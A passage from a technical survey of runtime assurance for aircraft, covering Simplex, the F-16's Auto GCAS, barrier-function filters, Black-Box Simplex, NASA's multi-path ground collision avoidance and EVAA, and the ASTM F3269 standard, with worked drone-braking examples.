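By 2002 the idea had reached flight control. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) credits Barron Associates, a small research company, and Lockheed Martin with the original concept of "run time assurance", which it describes as similar to Simplex. The study, for the Air Force, concerned software that adapts or makes its own decisions. Such software can face too many situations for engineers to test beforehand.

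Clark and colleagues reviewed methods for calculating safe bounds for such software, checking those bounds in flight and making sure the checks finish on time. They found plenty of useful mathematics but no common framework that engineers could apply to autonomous vehicles.

AFRL funded a three-year project on such a framework. Clark was the programme manager, and John Schierman led the team from Barron Associates. Schierman's slides for *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describe how the team started from Simplex and added a choice of several recovery actions. The team also planned a monitor for each level of an aircraft's software, from the basic flight controls up to mission planning.

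Each monitor checks a contract, which states what one part of the software guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The flight controls might guarantee to keep the aircraft within 20 metres of its commanded path, provided the path has no overly tight turns. The level above must then avoid commanding such turns. Schierman expected the contracts to need different mathematics at different levels, with limits on tracking error for the flight controls and logical rules about the order of events for mission planning. Barron Associates published its study in 2015.

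The 2022 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues applies the term RTA to systems that oversee people as well as software. Auto GCAS therefore counts as RTA, with the pilot as the unproven primary controller, although engineers flew early versions well before anyone used the term. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers in many fields have independently reinvented the idea under names such as sandboxing, safety filtering and emergency braking.

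After a takeover, a *reversionary* controller, as in Simplex, does the rest of the job at lower performance, while a *recovery* controller, as in Auto GCAS, deals with the emergency and returns control as soon as possible. The tutorial focuses on recovery controllers.

### Safe now and safe for ever

Unlike a sorting program, which can discard a bad answer and start again, an aircraft cannot undo a bad command. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state includes the aircraft's position, speed and direction.

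The **constraint set** contains every state that breaks no limit now. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the set contains every state in which they are at least that far apart, even those in which they are about to collide.

The **safe set** contains the states from which the engines, brakes or control surfaces are physically able to keep the aircraft within the limits forever.

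Take a drone flying straight at a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a. It stops after v/a seconds, and its average speed while braking is v/2. The distance it needs is therefore:

d ≥ (v/a) × (v/2) = v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 60 metres from the wall, it is in the safe set. At 40 metres, it is still in the constraint set because it has broken no limit, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. A monitor that checked only for collisions would therefore detect the problem too late.

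The safe set for a particular fallback can be smaller than the largest one possible. Suppose this drone could turn but not brake, like a small aeroplane that has to keep flying. With a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, its turning circle at 20 metres per second has a radius of v²/a, or 100 metres. It would have to start turning twice as far from a long wall as a drone that could stop would have to start braking.

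### Calculating the safe set beforehand or checking it in flight

For the braking drone, engineers can work out the safe set before take-off and store it as a formula. In flight, the monitor only has to compare two numbers. Hobbs and colleagues call this an explicit approach.

In a more realistic example from Clark and colleagues, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. A computer calculates which relative positions would lead to a conflict if one aircraft stayed on course, which if it turned left and which if it turned right. A position that leads to a conflict in all three cases is unsafe whatever that aircraft does.

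Such calculations quickly become too large as variables are added. A grid with 100 points for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for four. A standard model of a rigid aircraft's motion has twelve variables, which would need 10²⁴ points. Clark and colleagues describe a software toolbox for one grid-based method, where even four variables are a challenge. Other methods avoid the grid but often find only a small part of the true safe set, so the monitor takes over earlier than necessary.

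The alternative is to check only the aircraft's present situation. The computer simulates the fallback from there and tests whether the path stays within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit approach, because the computer never calculates the boundary of the safe set. Auto GCAS works this way, repeatedly predicting its recovery maneuver.

A simulation cannot run for ever, so it has to end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. A car or a hovering drone can stop, an aeroplane can circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from its neighbours. Engineers usually find such states from their knowledge of the vehicle. They need to calculate only this small set of safe states beforehand, and the simulation then shows whether the vehicle can reach one of them.

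In-flight simulation is also easier to adjust when conditions change. If an F-16 drops a bomb, the computer can update the aircraft's weight and drag, whereas a stored safe set might need recalculating. But small errors in the model build up along the simulated path, so longer predictions are less reliable. The computer also checks the path only at separate points. If it checked the drone's path every tenth of a second, those points would be up to 2 metres apart, and a wire could lie between them. Engineers can space the points more closely or widen the margin around obstacles.

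### Switching to the fallback or altering the command

Kerianne Hobbs told AFRL that RTA can modify an unsafe signal or replace it. Simplex replaces the primary controller's command with the fallback's. Active set invariance filtering modifies the command only as much as safety requires. It usually relies on control barrier functions like the one Altunkaya and Özkol used for their simulated F-16.

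For the drone, a suitable barrier is h = 2ad − v², which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets h shrink, but no faster than k times its present value per second. If u is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, this gives:

u ≤ −a + k(2ad − v²)/(2v)

The computer lets through any command that meets this condition and replaces any other with the nearest one that does. With k = 1 per second and the same speed and brakes as before, the two methods compare as follows.

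| Distance from wall at 20 m/s | Switching | Altering the command |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | No restriction | No restriction |
| 70 m | No restriction | The drone may not speed up |
| 60 m | No restriction | It must brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | It must brake at 4 m/s² | It must brake at 4 m/s² |

The filter intervenes more smoothly but earlier. Hobbs and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated both methods on a vehicle approaching an obstacle. Engineers can choose a larger k to delay the intervention. With k = 5 per second, the drone could hold its speed until it was 54 metres from the wall, but the braking would then build up much more abruptly.

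Switching can also make the controls chatter. The fallback slows the drone until it is just inside the safe set, the primary controller speeds it up again, and the monitor switches back to the fallback. One remedy is to latch the fallback, as Auto GCAS does, so that it stays in control until a separate condition is met.

The better method depends on the job. Switching suits the F-16 because its pilots wanted a late, forceful recovery that resembled the one in their training. Gradual changes work better for the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers can run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet. Its staff cannot check every program beforehand, so a barrier filter changes the robots' commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

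The filter needs more computing power than a switch. It also needs a fallback in case the computer cannot find a command that satisfies the rule.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hobbs and colleagues state that if the mechanism's output is always verifiably safe, the system stays safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. The proof is about a mathematical model, though, and applies to a real drone only if five premises hold.

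The monitor relies on an accurate model of the drone. If a worn motor reduces the drone's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The monitor still triggers braking at 50 metres, so the drone hits the wall at 10 metres per second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after physical damage, because the damaged vehicle no longer behaves like the one the fallback was designed for.

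**Disturbances stay within a known bound.** Engineers cannot predict each gust, but they can require the fallback to work for every gust up to a certain strength. If gusts can reduce braking by up to 1 metre per second squared, the monitor has to act at 67 metres. A gust that reduced braking by twice as much throughout the stop would still drive the drone into the wall at more than 11 metres per second. Designing for stronger gusts would protect against this, but the monitor would then intervene earlier on calm days too.

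**The sensors are right.** If the distance reading is 10 metres too long, the drone starts braking 40 metres from the wall and hits it. If the reading is much too short, the drone may stop when there is no wall nearby. Integrity checks like the F-16's can prevent these needless stops, but they leave the drone unprotected until the data are reliable again.

**The fallback must work wherever the monitor may call it.** Braking keeps the drone from hitting the wall but may cause a collision with another drone close behind. The stopped drone also won't stay safe if its battery is nearly flat and it has nowhere to land. Auto GCAS's fallback doesn't work when the F-16 is flying too slowly to pull 2 g.

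**The monitor is fast enough.** Clark and colleagues point out that the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor detects a problem and switches controllers. Every state that the unproven controller could reach in that time must therefore be in the fallback's safe set. Suppose the drone takes half a second to react, and the faulty controller accelerates at 4 metres per second squared during that time. The drone covers 10.5 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act at 71 metres instead of 50.

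The monitor and switch could also contain mistakes, and so could any monitor added to check them. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping these parts simple enough to prove correct separately, then combining the proofs using contracts like those in Schierman's project.

Auto GCAS does not offer the full guarantee even when all five premises hold, because its pilot can override it, whereas in the theory the primary controller cannot override the monitor.

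### Black-Box Simplex

The need for a proven fallback limits where engineers can use Simplex. Standard methods can produce both the fallback and the switching rule for a vehicle whose motion follows linear equations, but most aircraft have nonlinear equations and no such direct method exists for them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking the fallback's plans in flight instead of proving the fallback beforehand.

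The system always keeps one complete escape plan that has passed its checks. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The fallback controller adds a series of commands that should bring the vehicle to safety afterwards.
3. A trusted decision module checks the whole series. If it would keep the vehicle safe for ever, it becomes the new stored plan. If not, the old plan stays.
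4. The vehicle carries out the first command in the stored plan.

Suppose the drone is 65 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and each step lasts half a second. The two controllers propose one more step at full speed, followed by braking. That step would bring the drone to 55 metres, where it can still stop, so the module accepts the plan. At 55 metres they propose the same thing, but the drone would then start braking at 45 metres, too close to stop, so the module rejects the plan. The drone instead brakes as the earlier plan specified and stops 5 metres from the wall.

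The proof of safety is that the vehicle starts with a safe plan and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the vehicle always has one to follow. Neither controller has to be correct, and both can be neural networks. If a controller crashes or a check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the stored plan.

Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that a module could satisfy the safety proof by rejecting every new plan. They therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if it never makes escape impossible, the fallback controller always finds an escape when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback controller makes the system less useful without making it less safe.

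In one simulation, 15 F-16s controlled by neural networks flew across a circle towards each other, and two collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout. The other case study used the method to coordinate a group of robots.

Mehmood and colleagues still assume an accurate model, which they consider reasonable because conventional control theory needs one too. But their method depends heavily on that model because the stored plan is a fixed list of commands, which cannot correct for a gust as an ordinary controller would. The check therefore has to allow for every possible gust over the whole plan, and in rough conditions few long plans may pass. Auto GCAS simulates its recovery in flight but always uses the same roll and pull-up, which engineers have tested thoroughly.

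### When runtime assurance is unsuitable

Hobbs and colleagues warn that RTA adds cost and complexity. It can require more certification testing and add parts that can fail, and it gives hackers more to attack.

They advise designers against using RTA if a simple controller could do the job, or if engineers can adequately test or exhaustively verify the primary controller. Designers should also ask whether a failure would endanger people or the mission, since RTA may be a needless complication if it would not. RTA makes sense when the task is critical, only a complex controller can perform it, and engineers cannot certify that controller by conventional means.

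A fighter pilot meets those conditions about as well as a neural network does. The flying is dangerous, no simple autopilot can replace the pilot in a dogfight, and no test can prove in advance that the pilot will stay conscious in the next hard turn.

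## Drones and light aircraft: escape in several directions, 2012 to 2024

The F-16 needs only one escape manoeuvre because it can pull 5 g and then climb steeply, and most aircraft can do neither. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, as LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) point out in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study of light aircraft for the FAA. In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, the pull-up formula gives a height loss of about 1,640 metres at 2 g and 450 metres at 5 g, so the 2 g pull would have to start nearly seven seconds sooner. These figures serve only for comparison, because no light aircraft could fly that dive.

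Climbing is the other weakness. A small drone that climbs at 1,000 feet per minute while flying at 60 knots gains about one metre for every six it travels forward, so it cannot outclimb a slope steeper than about 9 degrees. It may still be able to avoid the slope by turning away. Banked at 40 degrees, it turns with a radius of about 116 metres and can reverse course within 12 seconds.

In a narrow canyon, though, there may be no room to turn, and climbing may be the only way out. Software for a weak aircraft therefore has to compare several escape paths. LeClair and colleagues report that a light aircraft with several paths available may need to pull much less g than engineers had expected from the work on fighters.

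### An app on a small drone

NASA tested escape in several directions on the Dryden Remotely Operated Integrated Drone (DROID), a small research aircraft that flew over the mountains near Edwards Air Force Base in 2012. Engineers turned the collision avoidance software into an Android app and connected an onboard smartphone to the drone's autopilot to show that the program and its terrain map could fit in a small, light device. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) describes the design, based on NASA's report on the tests.

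To make the map fit, the engineers cut the world's terrain data from 400 gigabytes to 170 megabytes, partly by replacing groups of height points with sloping tiles that followed the ground to within a set error. On a plain, one large tile could replace many points.

The app continually predicted three escape paths: a straight climb at 1,000 feet per minute, and climbing turns to the left and right at 40 degrees of bank and 800 feet per minute. It checked a strip of terrain around each path. The strip widened with distance because the drone's predicted position became less certain.

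To choose among the paths, NASA used a rule that engineers call "last man standing". The software does nothing while at least one path is clear. When the last clear path is about to close, it flies that one. The available reaction time is therefore the longest of the three:

available reaction time = max(t_left, t_straight, t_right)

Each t is the number of seconds that escape will remain possible. Adding a path can lengthen the available reaction time but never shorten it, so extra paths reduce nuisance activations without weakening the recovery. However, by the time the software acts, only one escape is left, so the drone has no alternative if the prediction for that path is wrong.

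The system worked in the 2012 flights. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA successfully test Auto GCAS on small UAVs* (2012) reports that it repeatedly pulled up or turned sharply to avoid terrain, and NASA (2012) published a photograph of the drone making a hard right climbing turn away from a rocky ridge. Air Cache (2012) reports that the drone made five automatic fly-ups and ridge crossings on the last two flights. Five are enough to demonstrate the idea, but far too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

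The tests also exposed a weakness in the earlier arrangement, which needed constant contact with the ground control station. Skoog, who managed this project too, said the radio link often dropped out just as the drone needed to avoid the mountain. With the phone on board, recoveries still began close to the last possible moment.

Wind was harder to deal with because it can push a light, slow aircraft well away from its predicted path. NASA recommended including wind in the prediction once it exceeded 15 to 30 per cent of the aircraft's speed, which is only 9 to 18 knots for a drone flying at 60 knots.

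### Three paths or five

Trombetta, an Air Force major, wanted to adapt NASA's method to large military aircraft, which also lack a fighter's ability to climb. His project at the Air Force Test Pilot School, Have ESCAPE, used a Calspan-owned Learjet whose computer-controlled flight controls let it imitate other aircraft. The mountains were simulated, so the crew could fly a collision course with no real mountain ahead.

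The team tested two versions of the software. One could escape with a straight climb or a level turn to either side, and the other could also make a climbing turn to either side. Both acted only when every path, with a safety margin included, would lead to a collision, and then chose the path with the longest time to impact.

Trombetta compared the results with the best escape paths found by a program that searched through possible manoeuvres instead of choosing from a short list. That program was too slow to use in flight. He concluded that three paths would be enough if all of them climbed. NASA had used this arrangement on its drone, and it needs less computing than five paths.

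Have ESCAPE also showed that a successful recovery depends on more than choosing the right path. Trombetta recommended controlling the angle of climb more precisely and adapting the manoeuvre to how the aircraft was flying at the start. He also wanted the software to keep checking the terrain during the recovery, since a path that looked clear at first may not stay clear.

A later Test Pilot School project, Have MEDUSA, returned to five paths and used a more detailed model of the Learjet's motion. Gahan (2019) reports the results in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*. The software predicted each path 30 seconds ahead and updated the predictions up to 12.5 times a second, or about once every 9 metres at 220 knots. It treated the terrain as 200 feet higher than the map showed, to allow time for processing and starting the manoeuvre.

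The predictions were less accurate than the team had required. For example, a 12-knot crosswind missing from the calculation would carry the aircraft about 185 metres to one side over 30 seconds. At the fastest update rate, however, the Learjet cleared the terrain in every case tested. Frequent updates start each prediction from the aircraft's latest position, although they don't correct a poor model, and the 200-foot buffer probably absorbed much of the remaining error.

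The team saw no tendency towards nuisance activations, and the crew liked how the system returned control. These results are encouraging for transport aircraft and bombers, but they come from a short series of flights in one small jet.

### Several monitors over one autopilot

An aircraft flying without a pilot must avoid the ground, and it may also have to keep clear of other aircraft, stay out of forbidden airspace and find somewhere to land if its engine fails. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) uses a separate monitor for each hazard. NASA began this stage of the work in 2015 and later developed it with the FAA and the US Department of Defense.

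In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog explain that they preferred several monitors to a single "mother of all" monitor because a collection of simple programs is more robust than one complicated program and easier to check part by part. But the monitors can call for conflicting actions, so the system needs a way to choose between them.

EVAA handles this in three steps:

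1. A monitor that detects a danger requests a manoeuvre and states the consequence of the danger it has found.
2. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the highest consequence.
3. Another component, the coupler, translates that request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot.

The Moral Compass applies an order of priority that engineers wrote beforehand. Human safety comes first, then preventing damage to property, including the aircraft itself, and then completing the mission (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*).

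An invented example shows how a conflict can arise. A drone with the same performance as NASA's is flying up a valley at 60 knots. Ahead is a ridge 60 metres higher than the drone. A steep wall stands 80 metres to its left, and forbidden airspace begins 100 metres to its right. Turning back takes 232 metres of width, twice the turning radius. Ignoring safety buffers, its options are:

| Escape path | Obstacle or limit | Last chance to begin |
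|---|---|---|
| Left climbing turn | The wall is too close | Already gone |
| Straight climb | The ridge is 60 m higher | 365 m before the ridge |
| Right climbing turn | The turn would go 132 m into forbidden airspace | About 116 m before the ridge |

A terrain monitor using the last-man-standing rule does not act before it is too late to climb, because a right turn would still avoid the ground. When it requests that turn, the airspace monitor flags it because it would take the drone into a forbidden area. If the area is empty, losing the drone is the worse outcome, so the Moral Compass should allow the turn. If airliners are descending through the area, the turn could endanger people. Because human safety takes priority over the drone, the right choice may then be to let the drone hit an uninhabited ridge.

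Ranking outcomes by consequence alone would be too crude, however, because the software would sacrifice the drone even if the chance of meeting an airliner were one in a billion. The software also needs some estimate of how likely each outcome is. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents* describes the Moral Compass as weighing the odds of safety, but those odds may be hard to estimate in the few seconds available.

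The drone in the example could also have avoided the conflict by climbing 365 metres before the ridge. It missed that chance because its terrain monitor counted the right turn as a usable escape. Separate monitors are easier to check, but they may need to share their limits so that one does not rely on an escape that another will reject.

When the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted NASA's plans to fly EVAA, the team switched to linked simulators, as Williams describes in *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021). Warwick reported in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA had delivered the software to several other agencies and planned to test it on a pair of HQ-90 drones, which take off vertically like a quadcopter and then fly on wings. The FAA was interested in using EVAA's terrain monitor to protect people in light aircraft.

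### Why light aircraft need it

General aviation, mostly private and training flights in small aircraft, is far more dangerous than airline travel. Hook and colleagues report that it accounted for 62 per cent of civil flying hours in the United States between 2000 and 2019 but more than 95 per cent of the deaths. They cite research estimating that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26 per cent of fatal accidents, or about 110 deaths a year. This estimate assumes a working system in every aircraft, including many old ones whose owners might not want to pay for it.

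The same research estimated that, beyond the accidents investigators classify as CFIT, the system could prevent more than half of the fatal accidents in which a pilot flies into cloud unintentionally and 16 per cent of those in which a pilot loses control in flight.

NASA first offered light-aircraft pilots a warning system. Plane & Pilot describes tests of NASA's improved software, iGCAS, in a Cirrus SR22, a four- or five-seat aircraft, over hilly and mountainous terrain. By 2018 NASA was presenting it as a phone or tablet app that would warn pilots of terrain hidden by darkness or fog (Kamlet, 2018, *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation*). A committee of the standards body RTCA also chose an advisory tool based on NASA's technology. The tool could be ready fairly quickly, would be voluntary to use, and would raise no regulatory issues.

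A terrain warning is more likely to work in a slow aircraft than in a fighter, because the pilot usually has more time to react. But LeClair and colleagues note that CFIT remains a problem even in light aircraft that have these warnings.

### The flight trial

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki work for Blackbird Aerospace, a California company whose project team included test pilots and engineers from the F-16 and F-35 programmes. They connected EVAA to a commercially available autopilot, autothrottle and cockpit display in a research aircraft. The autothrottle matters because a light aircraft has little speed to convert into height, and an incapacitated pilot cannot add power.

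The team flew 53 sorties totaling 61.3 hours. On some of them, the crew recreated the flight paths of CFIT accidents from the files of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and the system avoided the terrain. It also caused few nuisance activations during cruise, flight at 500 feet above the ground and operations around airports.

Re-flying accidents is a fair test of whether the system can handle the situations that kill pilots. It cannot show how the system would perform in a new kind of accident, and the crews knew what to expect. Sixty-one hours is also too short to find rare faults. Even so, the team found critical deficiencies in the EVAA software and described them in a separate technical report. LeClair and colleagues treated the software as a demonstrator and intended the lessons for the design of future systems.

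They want an automatic system for light aircraft to cause fewer nuisances than existing terrain warnings. Avoiding nuisances is easier on most civil flights than on combat missions. It is difficult on low flights through mountains, because a gentle autopilot has to act early and the pilot has a good reason to be near the terrain.

### The University of Tulsa evaluation

Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tested EVAA's terrain monitor on a much larger scale. They put a simulated Cessna 172, a common four-seat training aircraft, into more than 60,000 random situations, and the system prevented a collision in 98.45 per cent of them.

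Many of the failures happened in steep mountains at speeds close to the stall, where a light aircraft has little ability to climb or turn. The direction of escape also mattered:

| Recovery chosen | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|
| Right climbing turn | 98.78% |
| Straight climb | 97.65% |
| Left climbing turn | 96.61% |

Left turns failed nearly three times as often as right turns. In a separate test, Hook and colleagues found that the predicted path drifted from the simulated aircraft's true path in left turns, which probably explains at least part of the difference. Such errors are the weakness of the last-man-standing rule in practice, because an inaccurately predicted path can look open after it has closed.

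To measure nuisance activations, the team used recordings of real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. Most aircraft use ADS-B to broadcast their position and speed about once a second. The team reconstructed each flight from these broadcasts, including the bank angle, and checked whether EVAA would have taken over. It would have done so 6,757 times in 3,377 hours of flying, or about twice an hour, and at least once in 34 per cent of the 8,241 flights.

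Most of these activations occurred near runways. EVAA switches off its protection inside a rectangle around each known runway, which cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 in one month's data. But many aircraft still triggered the system just before they entered the rectangle. Student pilots practising repeated landings could trigger it on every circuit. The published counts imply that about 4 per cent of the flights produced more than 40 per cent of the activations.

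An unwanted takeover there could be dangerous because the aircraft is low and slow, and others may be nearby. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of a runway. That would prevent many nuisance activations, but it would also leave pilots unprotected if they descend into the ground on approach. The F-16 has the same gap in protection when its landing gear is down.

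The 34 per cent figure is somewhat too high as a measure of nuisance activations. Some activations were justified, such as those during practice emergency landings away from a runway. Others came from errors in the recorded altitude, although sudden false drops to ground level affected less than 1 per cent of the data. The reconstruction also left out the wind. These factors seem unlikely to account for thousands of activations.

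The result is hard to reconcile with Blackbird's flights. At Tulsa's average rate, Blackbird's 61.3 hours of flying would have produced more than 120 activations, too many for any crew to call the nuisance rate low. The two teams tested different versions of the software, and Blackbird's pilots were not students flying repeated circuits at a busy training airport. Blackbird's trial used real sensors and a real autopilot, but the Tulsa data cover far more hours of ordinary flying and are probably the better guide to what private pilots would tolerate.

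In the simulated dives, most recoveries began with plenty of room between the aircraft and the terrain, which helps to explain Tulsa's two main findings, the high protection rate and the frequent activations. The system could therefore wait longer in many situations, though not near the stall in steep mountains. Hook and colleagues recommend further tuning.

The FAA published the Tulsa evaluation in March 2025. It reports that no automatic system was yet available for general aviation.

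## What ASTM F3269 requires: the 2017 and 2021 editions

NASA's EVAA software helped persuade the FAA that runtime assurance could be a way to certify autonomous aircraft. Hook and Skoog report the agency's reaction as "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, set up a working group under Stephen Cook to write a standard based on the idea. The nine-page *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* came out in 2017.

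That is NASA's view of its own influence. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, trace the standard to a longer line of work that includes Simplex and the studies for AFRL. They belonged to a second working group, chaired by George Wilber of Boeing, which revised the standard after comments from industry and regulators. Its members and advisers came from the FAA, aircraft companies, universities, AFRL and the German Aerospace Center. ASTM approved their version in July 2021 and published it that November as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), now 21 pages long. ASTM still lists this edition as active, and no newer edition or public draft had appeared by December 2026.

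Both editions are meant to allow the use of software and parts that cannot go through normal design assurance. The 2017 edition was for functions that would take more effort to certify conventionally than is reasonably practicable. The 2021 edition adds commercial reasons. A car component may have years of good service behind it but none of the paperwork that aviation requires, or a supplier may refuse to release its source code. Manufacturers also want to update advanced software often without repeating most of the certification work.

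The 2021 edition has 32 numbered requirements for what each part of the system must do. They don't set a minimum standard of performance, such as a maximum failure rate. A designer turns them into detailed requirements for a particular aircraft and then verifies those, so two compliant designs can differ greatly in safety.

### One sensor reading, from input to output

Suppose a machine-learned autopilot is flying a drone towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the range sensor reads 80 metres.

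The input manager checks this reading before any trusted part uses it. Data conditioning catches impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. Dynamic consistency checking compares independent measurements using a model of how the drone moves. At this speed the distance should shrink by 2 metres every tenth of a second, so a sudden jump from 80 to 140 metres is suspect, although either figure would be believable alone. The input manager also passes on the reading's accuracy and delay, because a distance that is half a second old is wrong by 10 metres.

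The autopilot is the complex function. It may use the checked reading or unchecked data from other sensors, and it sends its command to the switch. If the monitor must also check that command, it receives a copy through the input manager. After debate, the working group chose this routing so that corrupt data from the autopilot could not disrupt the monitor.

The safety monitor may watch the autopilot's commands, the output of the switch, the behaviour of the drone, or any combination of these. In this case it compares the drone's distance and speed with the trigger threshold. While the drone is on the safe side of the threshold, the monitor selects the autopilot. Once the drone crosses it, the monitor selects a recovery function that brakes the drone to a hover.

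The switch accepts selections only from the monitor and must always pass on exactly one command. The recovery function may use only checked data and must have its command ready when it is selected. If it cannot provide one, it should signal this to the monitor, which can then try another recovery function.

Qantas Flight 72 shows why the design of the input manager matters. The A330's computers compared three sources of data, but their logic let repeated spikes through. ASTM F3269 requires consistency checks but doesn't specify how to design them, so a similar flaw could remain unless the designers' own analysis or testing exposed it.

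### What needs assurance, and how much

Every part in this chain except the autopilot needs design assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the parts around a complex function need the same assurance level the function itself would have needed. That level depends on what could happen if the function failed with nothing to contain it. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function all need level A, the most demanding.

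Aircraft designers have long used a milder version of this approach. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard arrangement in which a simple monitor meets assurance level A and the complex function it monitors meets level C. F3269 goes further by not requiring the complex function to meet any level. This difference matters for neural networks because Fenn and colleagues found no agreed way to show that a network had met an assurance level or to determine its failure rate.

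ASTM recommends testing the complex function even when it is unassured, and warns designers not to use RTA to make up for a poor one. The 2017 edition suggested that repeated recoveries in a single mission could indicate that the function was not working properly. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Hook's team in which a manufacturer would get partial credit for any assurance already done on the function.

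A human can be either the complex function or a recovery function. In the standard's ground collision example, the pilot is the complex function, and therefore untrusted, because a licence does not cover every way a person can fail. In another example, the pilot is a backup recovery function, even though recovery functions are supposed to be assured.

A pilot who might pass out in a 9-G turn can still be a good backup to an autopilot in gentle cruising flight. But the designer has to allow for the pilot's reaction time. Airline pilots took 5.4 seconds on average to respond to ground warnings, and in that time the drone would travel 108 metres, more than twice its braking distance.

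### Auto GCAS as the worked example

The standard's first appendix describes a generic ground collision avoidance system and cites the F-16's as one already in service. The F-16 system's parts correspond roughly to the standard's as follows.

| Part in F3269 | Equivalent in Auto GCAS |
|---|---|
| Complex function | The pilot |
| Input manager | Integrity checks on the navigation, terrain and aircraft data |
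| Safety monitor | Software that predicts a recovery and compares it with the terrain |
| Trigger threshold | The predicted recovery touches the terrain profile plus its safety buffer |
| Predefined bound | The ground |
| Switch | Flight control software that replaces the pilot's commands with the autopilot's |
| Recovery function | The autopilot's roll and 5-g pull-up |

The F-16 system doesn't fully match the standard, partly because it is much older. An F-16 pilot can cancel a recovery, but the standard's switch accepts selections only from the monitor. A compliant design would have to send the pilot's cancel signal through the monitor or put the override outside the runtime assurance system.

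The assurance also differs, because the F-16's prediction software does not have to meet the same standards as the software that moves the controls. That is reasonable for a piloted fighter, because the pilot is no worse off than without the system if the monitor misses a dive, whereas a violent manoeuvre at the wrong moment creates a new danger. But if a learned autopilot is allowed to fly only because a monitor can catch its mistakes, that monitor needs as much assurance as the software that moves the controls.

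Other appendices cover a wider range of aircraft. Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an example of a light-aircraft autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls directly.

Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy based another example on an experimental aircraft that he and others had flown over two decades. The aircraft's neural network learns the differences between the real aircraft and the model engineers used to design the controller. A safety pilot takes over if anything looks wrong. The appendix treats flights beyond the pilot's sight separately, since a person on the ground is then a much weaker fallback.

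The German Aerospace Center's example is a cargo drone that flies low over unpopulated land. If it crosses a virtual boundary, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area, even though this may sacrifice the drone. The remaining appendix gives an example of how to meet the timing requirement.

### What changed in 2021

The 2017 edition covered the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 edition applies to any "larger system" that contains an RTA system, such as a whole aircraft, an engine, or software that combines readings from several sensors. It also allows for crewed aircraft and ground equipment, although the working group was still thinking mainly of drones.

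The 2017 edition defined a "complex function" as software whose behaviour is difficult to predict. The 2021 edition also changed this definition, to cover any hardware or software without accepted design assurance, so a simple car part with no aviation documentation now counts as complex.

ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows several other changes of wording:

| 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|
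| Pedigreed and non-pedigreed components | Assured and unassured functions |
| Pre-defined limits, or "hard limits" | Predefined bounds |
| Trigger thresholds for each recovery, or "soft limits" | Safety monitor trigger threshold |
| Recovery control function | Recovery function |

In the 2017 edition, the monitor watched the state of the aircraft. The 2021 edition lets it also watch the complex function directly, which may give earlier warning of trouble. For example, the monitor can detect a command to accelerate towards the wall before the drone has gained any speed.

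Designers can now build the safety monitor from several smaller ones, as NASA did in EVAA. If these recommend different recoveries, a component called an arbitrator must choose one. The standard requires an order of priority and suggests choosing the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome, but leaves the method to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues say arbitration needs more research.

NASA had also made a change to the 2017 design that the new edition did not require. Hook and Skoog added a second switch for when the data become unreliable, so that the safety monitors could keep working in an emergency. A single-switch design has to handle unreliable data inside the monitor. Otherwise the aircraft may lose its protection, as the F-16 in South Korea did when its navigation data failed.

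### Bounds, thresholds and the time between them

The predefined bounds are limits the aircraft must never cross, such as the wall in the drone example. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the RTA system, even if the complex function caused the problem. Crossing the trigger threshold is normal and starts a recovery.

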